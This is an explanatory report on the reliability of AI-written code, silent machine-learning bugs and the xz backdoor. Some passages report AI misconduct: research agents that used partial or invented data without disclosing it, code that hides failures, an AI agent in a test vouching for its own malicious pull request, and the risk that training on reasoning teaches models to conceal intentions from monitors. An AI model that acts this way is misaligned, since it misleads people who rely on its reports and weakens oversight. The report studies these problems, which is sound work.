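Studies of public repositories suggest the opposite of what the experiments found, though they mostly count all bugs, not just security flaws. Khosravani and Mockus looked at more than 60 million bug-fixing commits and checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If AI commits caused bugs as often as other commits, their share of these previous changes should be about the same as their share of all commits. They found that Claude Code's commits came just before a fix only 0.33 times as often as expected, compared with 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider, two other AI agents.

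These ratios are very low, but they have other possible explanations. The previous change to a file is often not the one that caused the bug. The measure also counts only fixes by people, so it misses bugs that agents introduced and later fixed. Developers may also give agents easier work. Khosravani and Mockus found that fixes made up a larger share of agents' commits than of people's.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs, and that the rate fell over time. They suggest that better models may be one reason. Another is that people have had less time to find bugs in recent changes, which would make any new code look safer than old code.

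Results on security flaws are mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found no excess of risky patterns in agents' pull requests to popular projects. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities, but AI accounted for a larger share of the vulnerabilities introduced than of those fixed. The gap was widest in C# (7.6 percentage points) and PHP (4.9). Neither result gives a flaw rate, which would also require knowing how much of the code AI had written.

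*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined "silent" pull requests from AI agents, those that prompted no discussion, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. However, a pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as no change, and most of the agents often introduced and fixed the same type of flaw. Pull requests that added vulnerabilities were as likely to be accepted as those that removed them. The flaws linked to accepted pull requests included unsafe loading of data from untrusted sources, a familiar danger in machine learning, where programs often load model files made by other people.

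AI models often write vulnerable code when nobody asks them to consider security, and early assistants made their users' code less secure. It is still unknown whether developers write less secure code with current coding agents than without them.

### Whether newer models do better

In 2026, AI models passed an average of 56% of Veracode's security tests, barely up from 55% a year earlier. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that six of the eleven models on the summer leaderboard passed between 50% and 53%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that reason before answering did only slightly better than those that don't, passing 56% against 51%.

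However, an average over more than a hundred models includes many that few developers would choose for serious work. The leader that summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68%. By the end of October, Claude and GPT-6 models led the leaderboard, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described the progress as slow. *Broken by Default* also found that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 62.4% of the prompts and the later GPT-4.1 for 54.0%. Both models are now old, and the study did not test the strongest models of late 2026. The best models have clearly improved at writing secure code, but far less than they have at writing code that works.

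One reason may be that developers notice when code doesn't run but not when it is insecure, so AI companies have had more incentive to make code work than to make it secure. Training aimed at security does help. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained a model to plan for security, write secure code and test it, using feedback from running the programs. The share of tasks in the BaxBench benchmark that the model solved securely on its first attempt rose by 6.9 percentage points. Practising all of these skills worked better than adding more coding examples.

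Users can also make AI-written code safer. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found that the most effective measures were asking for security in the prompt and using an agent configured for security. Veracode and DryRun gave no such instructions, so their results fairly represent a careless user's work, but an experienced maintainer should get safer code from the same model.

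### AI-found flaws and the delay in fixing them

AI models are also very good at finding vulnerabilities, including those in code written by people. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical CVEs, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The increase began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 has since far exceeded FIRST's forecast. It had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

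These numbers count newly discovered flaws, many of which had probably existed for years, so they do not mean that software suddenly became less safe. If AI models search all code more thoroughly, future counts of AI-introduced vulnerabilities, including the Vibe Security Radar's, will rise even if the quality of AI-written code stays the same. The lab's published data end in March, just before the surge in discoveries began.

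So far, defenders seem to have gained more from AI than attackers have. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities criminals use, found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation "for now".

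Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the new version. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be recent, mistaken, or fixed without an update to the ledger, but record-keeping alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

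Advisory databases have also fallen behind. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, five times its usual monthly number, but still could not keep up with the reports it received, according to Pixee. The reports also add to the workload of open-source maintainers, who must verify each one and write and release a fix, while also handling pull requests from agents. Before they fix a flaw, an attacker with a similar AI model may find it independently.

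Security fixes written by AI agents still need to be checked. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that these patches often contained weaknesses of their own, such as flaws that let an attacker insert commands or reach files outside the permitted folder. Maintainers merged many of these patches anyway. When they rejected one, it was often because the discussion had gone quiet or tests were missing, and less often because of a clear technical fault.

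## Errors that change training or test results without a crash

The vulnerability counts in the previous section include only flaws that someone found and published a warning about. Many errors in machine learning code are never reported this way. The program trains a model slightly worse than it should, or gives it the wrong test score, and then finishes normally. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) uses the term "silent bugs" for errors that make software compute the wrong thing without a crash, a hang or an error message.

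Errors that change training or test results without a crash are common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs gave incorrect results without a crash. The true share may be higher, because developers can only fix the bugs they notice.

### Why faulty code still runs

Gwardys (2026) points out in *torchtest2* that the correct output of deep learning code is unknown. A test therefore can't compare the output with a known answer, as it could for a payroll program. Nobody can work out by hand what a model's weights should be after training. Developers judge the code by how well the model performs, but poor performance can also result from poor data, unsuitable settings or bad luck. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical training runs, even with the same random seeds, differed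 in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. A bug that lowers accuracy by one point could easily pass for ordinary variation.

During training, developers mostly watch the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the training data. It should fall as the model learns. But a model can also learn from the wrong data, or with part of its machinery broken. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tested three training frameworks with five recent models and found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that passed the checks for stable training. Their examples include:

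- **Wrongly loaded weights.** When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns in some of the model's matrices. The matrices were square, so their shape looked right. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell.
- **A missing training target.** For GLM-5.3-Flash, the code excluded the end-of-reply token from the loss, and training therefore did not teach the model when to stop.
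- **Lost updates.** In a run that stored weights at low precision, 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed stayed the same. The loss looked normal.
- **A forgotten counter.** After an interrupted run resumed, the program had lost count of its training steps. Its loss was then as much as 3.7% away from that of a run without a break. Runs without a break were never more than 0.02% apart.

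Tests that require exact values would catch more of these errors, but computers round numbers differently depending on the chip and the order of the calculations, so many tests have to allow some difference. In one of the checks that Wen and colleagues used, errors reached 3.44 times the normal noise in runs with no known defect and were as low as 4.35 times the noise in runs that failed because of a known defect, which leaves little room between healthy and faulty runs.

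*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs into nine types and concludes that no universal test could reliably catch them all. The cause is also rarely clear from the symptoms. The University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026) examines 90 silent errors in the inference servers vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom was plausible text that scored worse on benchmarks, and the causes were spread across the whole software stack.

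Gwardys built a set of quick checks for new models and tested them on 191 models of kinds not used to develop the checks. They caught 78% of the bugs he had inserted. They did much worse on bugs that had occurred in practice, because checks run before training can't detect most of those. Only 3 of 28 bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 from a collection of training errors were detectable at that stage. The checks also found a real bug in timm, a library of image models, that made a model's prediction for one image depend on the other images processed with it. This bug closely resembles the one reported for grouped texts in the first section's example.

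### A training error noticed in 2021 and fixed in 2024

The best-known silent error in Transformers was in gradient accumulation. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights after processing a batch of texts. If the batch doesn't fit in memory, the program splits it into mini-batches, calculates the adjustment for each, and adds these together before changing the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding.

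The faulty code calculated the wrong average loss when the mini-batches had different numbers of tokens. Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4, and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average over all 100 tokens is (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2. The faulty code averaged the two averages and got (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, so each token in the smaller mini-batch counted nine times as much as each token in the larger one.

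More generally, for *G* mini-batches, where mini-batch *i* has a total loss of *L*ᵢ over *m*ᵢ tokens, the correct loss is Σ*L*ᵢ / Σ*m*ᵢ. The faulty code computed (1/*G*) Σ(*L*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ). The two results are equal when every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, so a test with equal token counts would have passed.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with discovering the gradient accumulation problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. It lasted so long partly because it could look like rounding error. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user reported first-step losses of 4.0953 and 4.0978 for two ways of splitting the same batch, a difference of about 0.06%. Rounding was also a popular explanation in 2024, but the difference remained when researchers summed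 the results at higher precision.

Unsloth, which makes training software, found the cause by removing the division by the number of tokens, after which the loss curves for different splits matched. Its fix counts the tokens in the whole batch and divides by that total. Unsloth published the fix on 15 October 2024 and reported two days later that it had worked with Hugging Face to correct Hugging Face's training code. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now tells users who write their own loss function to include the batch's total count.

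Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be too high or too low. In a small training test, the weights moved further from the correct ones as the number of mini-batches grew. The test did not measure how much worse the models were, so the damage to models trained over those years is unknown.

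A later error in DeepSpeed, another training framework, reportedly affected published research. According to the podcast episode *How Two Silent Library Bugs Quietly Invalidated a Wave of Reasoning Papers* (2026), a pull request meant only to tidy the code introduced the error in September 2024. When one memory-saving option was on, DeepSpeed used only part of the training signal at each step. The error remained for more than a year and reached users of three popular training libraries built on DeepSpeed.

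### Three bugs that made Claude's answers worse

Errors in the software that runs a finished model can be just as hard to recognise. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation, and Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives further dates.

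| Cause | Models affected | When |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in | Sonnet 4; 16% of requests in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September |
| Wrongly configured servers that corrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug in an operation that picks out the most probable tokens | Mainly Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

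The first bug lasted a month. Claude kept answering, and because a model's answers normally vary, no single bad answer proved there was a bug. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports did not point to one cause. According to Anthropic's log, detailed reports from users helped isolate the bugs. By 12 September, the company had identified the causes and fixed or worked around them.

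Anthropic promised to run more evaluations and make them more sensitive. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company apparently had no unit tests (tests of one small piece of code) for the faulty operation, and that its published test for the compiler bug printed the output without checking it. He has a point, because a test of a single operation can compare the result with a known answer, while an evaluation of the whole model has to distinguish a small drop in quality from chance.

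### An error that weakened safety evidence

Another accident at Anthropic damaged evidence that researchers use to judge whether a model is safe. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers who rely on this try to hide the reasoning from the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour during training. Otherwise, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but conceals what it intends.

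*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood thinks that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught it by inspecting 100 random episodes. At a rate of 8%, a sample that size would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing no faulty episodes. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and a sample of 100 would nearly always have missed it.

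Redwood predicts that such accidents will become more likely as developers hand more work to AI models, arguing that the models mainly optimize for whatever somebody might check. Redwood does not report that AI-written code caused either error.

### Scoring errors on a public leaderboard

The program that scores a model may be faulty even when the model works properly. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, included a test of 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Models had to end each answer with a sentence in a set format. The scoring program extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it to a formula, and compared it with the correct answer.

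Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows that the leaderboard's program for checking math answers made mistakes at every stage. It rejected correct answers that weren't in the sentence it expected, could not read "100%", and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. In July 2024, the Hugging Face user invalid-access noted in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72, and asked whether something needed fixing. Hugging Face traced the problem after seeing that Qwen models scored far below the results their developers had reported, and it published corrected scores in February 2025.

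The fix changed three lines of code to switch the leaderboard to a better scoring program. Hugging Face then rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. They gained 4.66 points on average, but the gains were very uneven. The old ranking had partly measured how models formatted their answers, and scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because these models usually wrote answers in a notation that the old program could not read.

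The leaderboard had a similar problem earlier with DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* explains that the program cut off each answer at the first full stop, so a correct 12.25 became 12. In a closer study of five models, none got a decimal answer right. The program also failed to recognise a number followed by a line break. Hugging Face noticed the problem within three weeks because most models scored below 10 out of 100, even those that did well on other tests. It removed DROP from the leaderboard because correcting the results properly would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples.

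The evaluation library that supplied the DROP test had followed the benchmark's official code very closely, so comparing the two would probably not have revealed the error. Wen and colleagues' checks have the same limit. They compare training frameworks with each model's original implementation, which is Hugging Face's code for the models they studied. If a framework runs that same code, the comparison cannot reveal a bug in it.

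People noticed both scoring errors because the results were absurd. An error that lowers every model's score by a point or two might go unnoticed, so documented errors are probably larger than typical ones.

### The closest test on AI-written changes

None of these errors is known to come from AI-written code, and the one in gradient accumulation is older than today's coding agents. The closest public test of whether agents' changes cause silent errors is the experiment in which Hugging Face merged hundreds of their pull requests into a copy of Transformers. The company ran three small language models with the original library and with the copy, and scored them on three benchmarks. Every score was the same in both versions:

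| Benchmark | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM2-360M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Hugging Face concludes that nothing broke. The result makes a serious fault in loading or running these three models unlikely, but the test was too small to rule out subtler faults.

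Hugging Face does not give the number of questions in each benchmark run, but all nine scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each run used only about 20. With 40 questions, about half of all possible scores would fall between these multiples, and the chance of all nine scores being multiples of 0.05 would be only about 1 in 500.

If a fault had a 1% chance of changing each answer, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 answers in one run would stay the same would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For all 180 answers, it would be 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%.

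Even this overstates how sensitive the test was, because a score changes only if a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. If the test had 20 questions, the models got only 29 of the 180 answers right. A fault that made 1% of correct answers wrong would leave all 29 unchanged about 75% of the time. The fault would have to make about 10% of correct answers wrong for the test to have a 95% chance of showing any change.

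The two scores of zero could not have fallen. They are also suspiciously low, because ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25. The smallest model may have answered in a form that the scoring program could not read, as happened on the leaderboard.

The benchmarks also ran only a small part of the library, and Hugging Face says the changes may have affected code outside that part. All three models tested process only text, but the agents' bug fixes often concerned models that also handle images or sound. Thirty-nine of the duplicate pull requests each changed a different model's file, while the test ran models from just two families. The test involved no training, so it could not have revealed an error like the one in gradient accumulation.

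The copy also lacked some of the changes the agents had submitted, because the agent that merged them ran checks along the way and rejected some. Hugging Face says it would like to compare the two versions on the library's full set of automated tests. Comparing the models' raw numerical outputs would also be more sensitive than comparing scores, because a small change in a calculation can alter the outputs without changing any final answer.

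### Other evidence on AI-written machine learning code

Studies of agents that write and run their own machine learning experiments report silent errors. *MLE-STAR* (2025) found that AI-written scripts sometimes used test data while preparing the training data, which can make a model look better than it is. Other scripts ignored some of the data they had been given. The MLE-STAR system now has a separate checker for each problem.

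*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. In one run, one of them, Agent Laboratory, evaluated its method on only part of the benchmark data. In other runs, a system made up new data. The finished papers did not disclose either practice, so readers could not have known that the results came from a different test than the full benchmark.

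In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers. When they had to write the code themselves, they ran the wrong experiment or did not check the result in 62 of 132 attempts. Agents also sometimes measured the wrong model or file, and stronger agents did so no less often.

*Deep-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4o solved 31% of deep learning programming tasks on the first try. It often misunderstood the task, more often than in general programming. The figure is out of date, but misunderstandings still occur. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave agents the same programming tasks five times and found that an agent sometimes submitted a wrong repair every time. The agent's attempts in these cases were very similar, which suggests that it kept misreading the task in the same way. Getting the same answer from repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that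 the answer is right.

AI models may also tend to write code that hides failures. For example, a program can catch an error while saving a file, then continue and report that the file was saved. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for such patterns. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings per file, 1.8 times the human average of 0.242. Parris suggests that training rewards models for code that appears to work, because human raters penalise a crash more than a wrong result.

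That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The scanner looks for patterns, some of which are harmless, and the files did not come specifically from machine learning projects. A language model reported far fewer problems in the same code than the scanner. Parris takes this as a sign that language models overlook hidden failures, but it could also mean that the scanner raises many false alarms.

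Some errors in AI-written code are easy to notice. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes an AI model that changed one word while moving code between files. The change caused an endless loop and crashed the system, so the developers knew that something was wrong.

A bug in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was much harder to notice. In March 2026, the company made a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's staff. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.

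Anthropic does not say who or what wrote the faulty code. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by June, so it may well have written this change. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

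## The xz backdoor of 2024

The backdoor that a maintainer planted in the compression tool xz was deliberate, unlike the errors in the previous section, which were accidents as far as anyone knows. Almost 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used Linux distributions, relied on xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The attacker used the name Jia Tan and did useful work on xz for more than two years before adding any malicious code. There is no sign that an AI took part.

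### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and he later maintained the software alone and unpaid. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the takeover from public emails and commits. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, followed by more that look harmless in hindsight.

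In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain on the mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the changes. In May, a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for the delays and wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens answered that Collin should know his limits and consider handing the project over. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

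Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities the attacker created to pressure Collin. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing list messages and found other accounts with a similar pattern. Eight new people joined the list during this period, and six were active only then. However, the study found no direct link between these accounts and Jia Tan, and some may have belonged to real users.

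By December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes without Collin's help. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to that month, while Cox dates it to March 2023. Over the next year, Jia Tan also took over most of the announcements, answered users' questions, and gained control of the project's website.

Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations. Such work needs little knowledge of the code and gets little scrutiny, but it keeps a contributor visible and makes them useful to a tired maintainer. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well. Only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious, all from 2024.

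### From the first malicious release to the discovery

The first release with the backdoor was public for just under five weeks before anyone identified it. Cox's timeline gives the main events:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.0 with the backdoor |
| 26 February | Debian adds it to "unstable", its development version |
| 27 February | Jia Tan starts emailing a Fedora developer to get the release into Fedora 40 |
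| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions begin to report memory errors in xz |
| 5 March | Debian moves 5.6.0 to "testing", the step before a stable release |
| 9 March | Jia Tan releases 5.6.1, with a changed backdoor and a supposed fix for the errors |
| 25 March | An account with almost no other history asks Debian to adopt 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Andres Freund privately warns Debian and other distributions |
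| 29 March | Freund publishes his findings |

Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He had noticed that remote logins on machines running Debian's development version used too much processor time, and a tool that checks for memory errors had reported problems. His disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), gives an example in which a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the malicious version and 0.3 seconds without it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, but then found the malicious code in the project's own releases.

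Other people came close to finding the backdoor in early March. Testers saw errors it caused more than three weeks before Freund's warning, but a maintainer with a good record offered an explanation and a fix. Freund kept investigating after the supposed fix.

### What the backdoor would have allowed

The backdoor affected OpenSSH, the program that administrators commonly use to log in to Linux servers remotely. An attacker with the right secret key could have run any command on an affected server without logging in. Red Hat's advisory, *CVE-2024-3094*, rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

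OpenSSH does not use xz. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and manages programs on Linux, and systemd used xz. Distributions that had not made this change, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, shipped the malicious versions without exposing OpenSSH to them. OpenSSH's developers could therefore have reviewed all their own code, and every package it needs, without finding the problem.

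The malicious versions mainly reached people who run unfinished software. Debian included them in its testing and unstable versions. In its advisory, Red Hat listed Fedora 41 and Rawhide, Fedora's development version, as affected, and said that no version of its main product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, was. In a separate alert, it added that some Fedora 40 beta users may have received 5.6.0, though the backdoor did not appear to work there. Red Hat later reported that the attack affected a very limited number of systems and that it found no sign of further tampering on them. It still reinstalled all its own machines that had run the affected versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

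A few more weeks might have changed this. Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan released the malicious versions shortly before planned releases from Red Hat and Debian. Cox mentions another possible reason for the timing. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd stop loading xz in this way, and the change was merged on 5 March. The developer wanted to reduce dependencies and didn't know about the backdoor, but the change would have defeated it once distributions adopted the new systemd. The attacker may have hurried to act before then, although nobody can confirm this.

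### Why the released package mattered

As the first section described, a released package can differ from the source code that reviewers read. In xz, one necessary part of the backdoor was only in the packages that Jia Tan built and released. The public repository contained other parts, which Red Hat describes as harmless on their own. The distributions that built xz from the released packages therefore got a working backdoor, but anyone who built it directly from the repository did not.

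Collin, whose GitHub name is Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan also signed both releases, having created them. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) explains that checking the signature could not have helped, because it was genuine and belonged to someone the project trusted. The US government had been promoting lists of a program's components as a security measure. Such a list would have correctly shown that the system contained xz 5.6.0, but Just Security considers it unlikely that the list alone would have revealed the backdoor.

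### Would more reviewers have stopped it?

One lesson is that no maintainer should be able to change important software alone. In April 2024, two organisations that support open-source projects recommended that a second developer review every change where possible, even a maintainer's (Ginn and Arasaratnam, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, 2024).

xz did not have this protection. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, counted 24 pull requests that Jia Tan had merged without anyone else's review. A rule against this would have forced the attacker to get each one past Collin. But it might not have been enough, because Collin worked on many of the commits in the final months and didn't notice the attack. He is even listed as the person who committed a change by Jia Tan that disabled a security feature. Cox thinks he probably missed the fault, though the record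 could be forged.

A small project also has to find a second reviewer it can trust. Collin had worked alone for years, and the helper he finally accepted was the attacker. Fake accounts could make this problem worse by vouching for each other. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent vouched for its own malicious pull request.

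Reviewers from outside the project would be harder for an attacker to co-opt. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* considers a rule under which two of three parties must approve a release: the project's maintainer, someone from a Linux distribution, and an independent auditor. An attacker would then have to steal a second key or get the malicious release past another party's inspection. This would be an improvement if the other parties inspected the released package before approving it. The rule would also require many skilled people to do dull work for thousands of small projects.

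After the attack, Collin took about six weeks to review one contributor's work, even though he knew that the contributor was malicious. He published the first draft of his review notes on 15 April and the final version, with clean releases, on 29 May.

### Would money have helped?

Many people blamed the backdoor on a lack of support for maintainers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that companies using open-source software must contribute money or developers' time. Ginn and Arasaratnam call support for maintainers the main deterrent against this kind of manipulation.

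The 2022 emails partly support the argument. Kumar and Ens used Collin's lack of time and his sense of duty against him, and a maintainer with paid help could have ignored them more easily. But funding doesn't help a maintainer tell whether a helpful volunteer is honest. Even with funding, Collin might still have welcomed Jia Tan, who was productive and asked for nothing.

The same alert describes a failed attempt to gain control of a popular JavaScript project. Several people with similar messages and overlapping email addresses urged the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, to update the project and make them maintainers. The foundation, which had security policies and staff to handle the request, refused. It also saw a similar pattern in two projects outside the foundation and warned their leaders. This is only weak evidence that an organisation's support would have prevented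 the xz backdoor, because these people asked for control outright after doing little work for the project, whereas Jia Tan worked for months first and let others do the asking.

Investment in open source has grown since the attack, but most of it goes to large, visible projects and leaves out many of the small ones they depend on, according to *Half a Second*, a book about the attack (Mastronardi, 2026). Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025. His project has also gained a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor to xz and to the Gentoo distribution, and Przymus and Durieux found the project more active than before Jia Tan arrived. The attention that followed the attack probably explains much of this, and other small projects cannot count on that attention.

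### Would building from public source have stopped it?

Distributions that built xz from its public repository would not have received a working backdoor. Arch Linux switched to building xz this way on 28 March, the day of Freund's private warning, and the Haiku operating system followed two days later.

It is unclear whether checking release tarballs against the git repository would have stopped the attacker, known as Jia Tan. In a Debian discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), the developer Vincent Bernat argued that Jia Tan would simply have put the missing part of the backdoor in the repository too. Another participant replied that someone might then have noticed it sooner, because more developers now build and test from the repository. Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and could have done what Bernat described, but the whole backdoor would then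 have been where more people look and where each change has a date, an author and a description.

Changing the method is also slow. In a late 2025 audit, *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?*, Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen found that only 93% of Debian's source packages had a history on its public code server. The exceptions included basic tools such as Bash. Even for the rest, Debian had no system to ensure that the public history matched what developers had uploaded. When Kekäläinen compared the two for a recent version of xz, he found one difference, a wrong timestamp that was clearly a mistake. The podcast Open Source Security (2025), which interviewed him about the audit, describes the original attack as nearly impossible to detect.

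One difficulty is that released packages often differ from their source for good reasons, such as to include automatically generated files. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* describes checking these differences by hand as hard and boring, and argues that people should spend the time on the source itself. Developers have since built tools for parts of the job, including one that traces a distribution's package back to its source and another that scans packages for backdoors. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) argues that reproducible builds, which let independent parties check that they get an identical program, could also have exposed the backdoor.

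Python packages on PyPI have the same weakness. In a forum thread about the attack, *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?*, a developer pointed out that even a package that exactly matches its repository could contain a backdoor, since the malicious code could go unnoticed in the repository for years.

Some projects are instead reducing how much outside code they load. Przymus and Durieux report that systemd is cutting its dependencies and that OpenSSH is looking for a way to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary. This approach does not depend on catching an attacker, and it nearly stopped the xz backdoor by accident.

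### Detecting a similar takeover

Security staff still find it hard to recognise a malicious contributor. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) summarises an industry meeting in September 2025 where participants said that they could rarely judge intent from a single commit and might need to consider the contributor's past. Participants in a government meeting two months earlier stressed that it is important to know who develops the software (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). But Jia Tan had a record of two years of good work, and few open-source projects check anyone's identity.

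Nealon tested whether public records could have provided a warning. He or she compared xz with 19 similar projects and looked for people who had begun to merge their own changes without review soon after joining. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had merged their own changes without review. After Nealon removed long-standing contributors and a few special cases, four people remained, including Jia Tan. Nealon then searched for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits but had been present for less than 20% of its history. This search also ended with four people, including Jia Tan.

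All the others turned out to be legitimate. One had merged 43 changes without review, starting only two months after joining, which looks more suspicious than Jia Tan's record. This person had become the main maintainer after meeting the previous main maintainer in person.

The results show that Jia Tan's behaviour was unusual, but they don't show that the method would find the next attacker. Nealon chose the search limits already knowing whom the searches should find, and the data included only one real attacker. At the same rate, a search of a million contributors would produce about 2,000 names, and someone would have to investigate each one. Such investigations might be feasible for a few hundred critical projects. Nealon warns against treating a flagged person as guilty, because many honest contributors use false names or have little other presence online.

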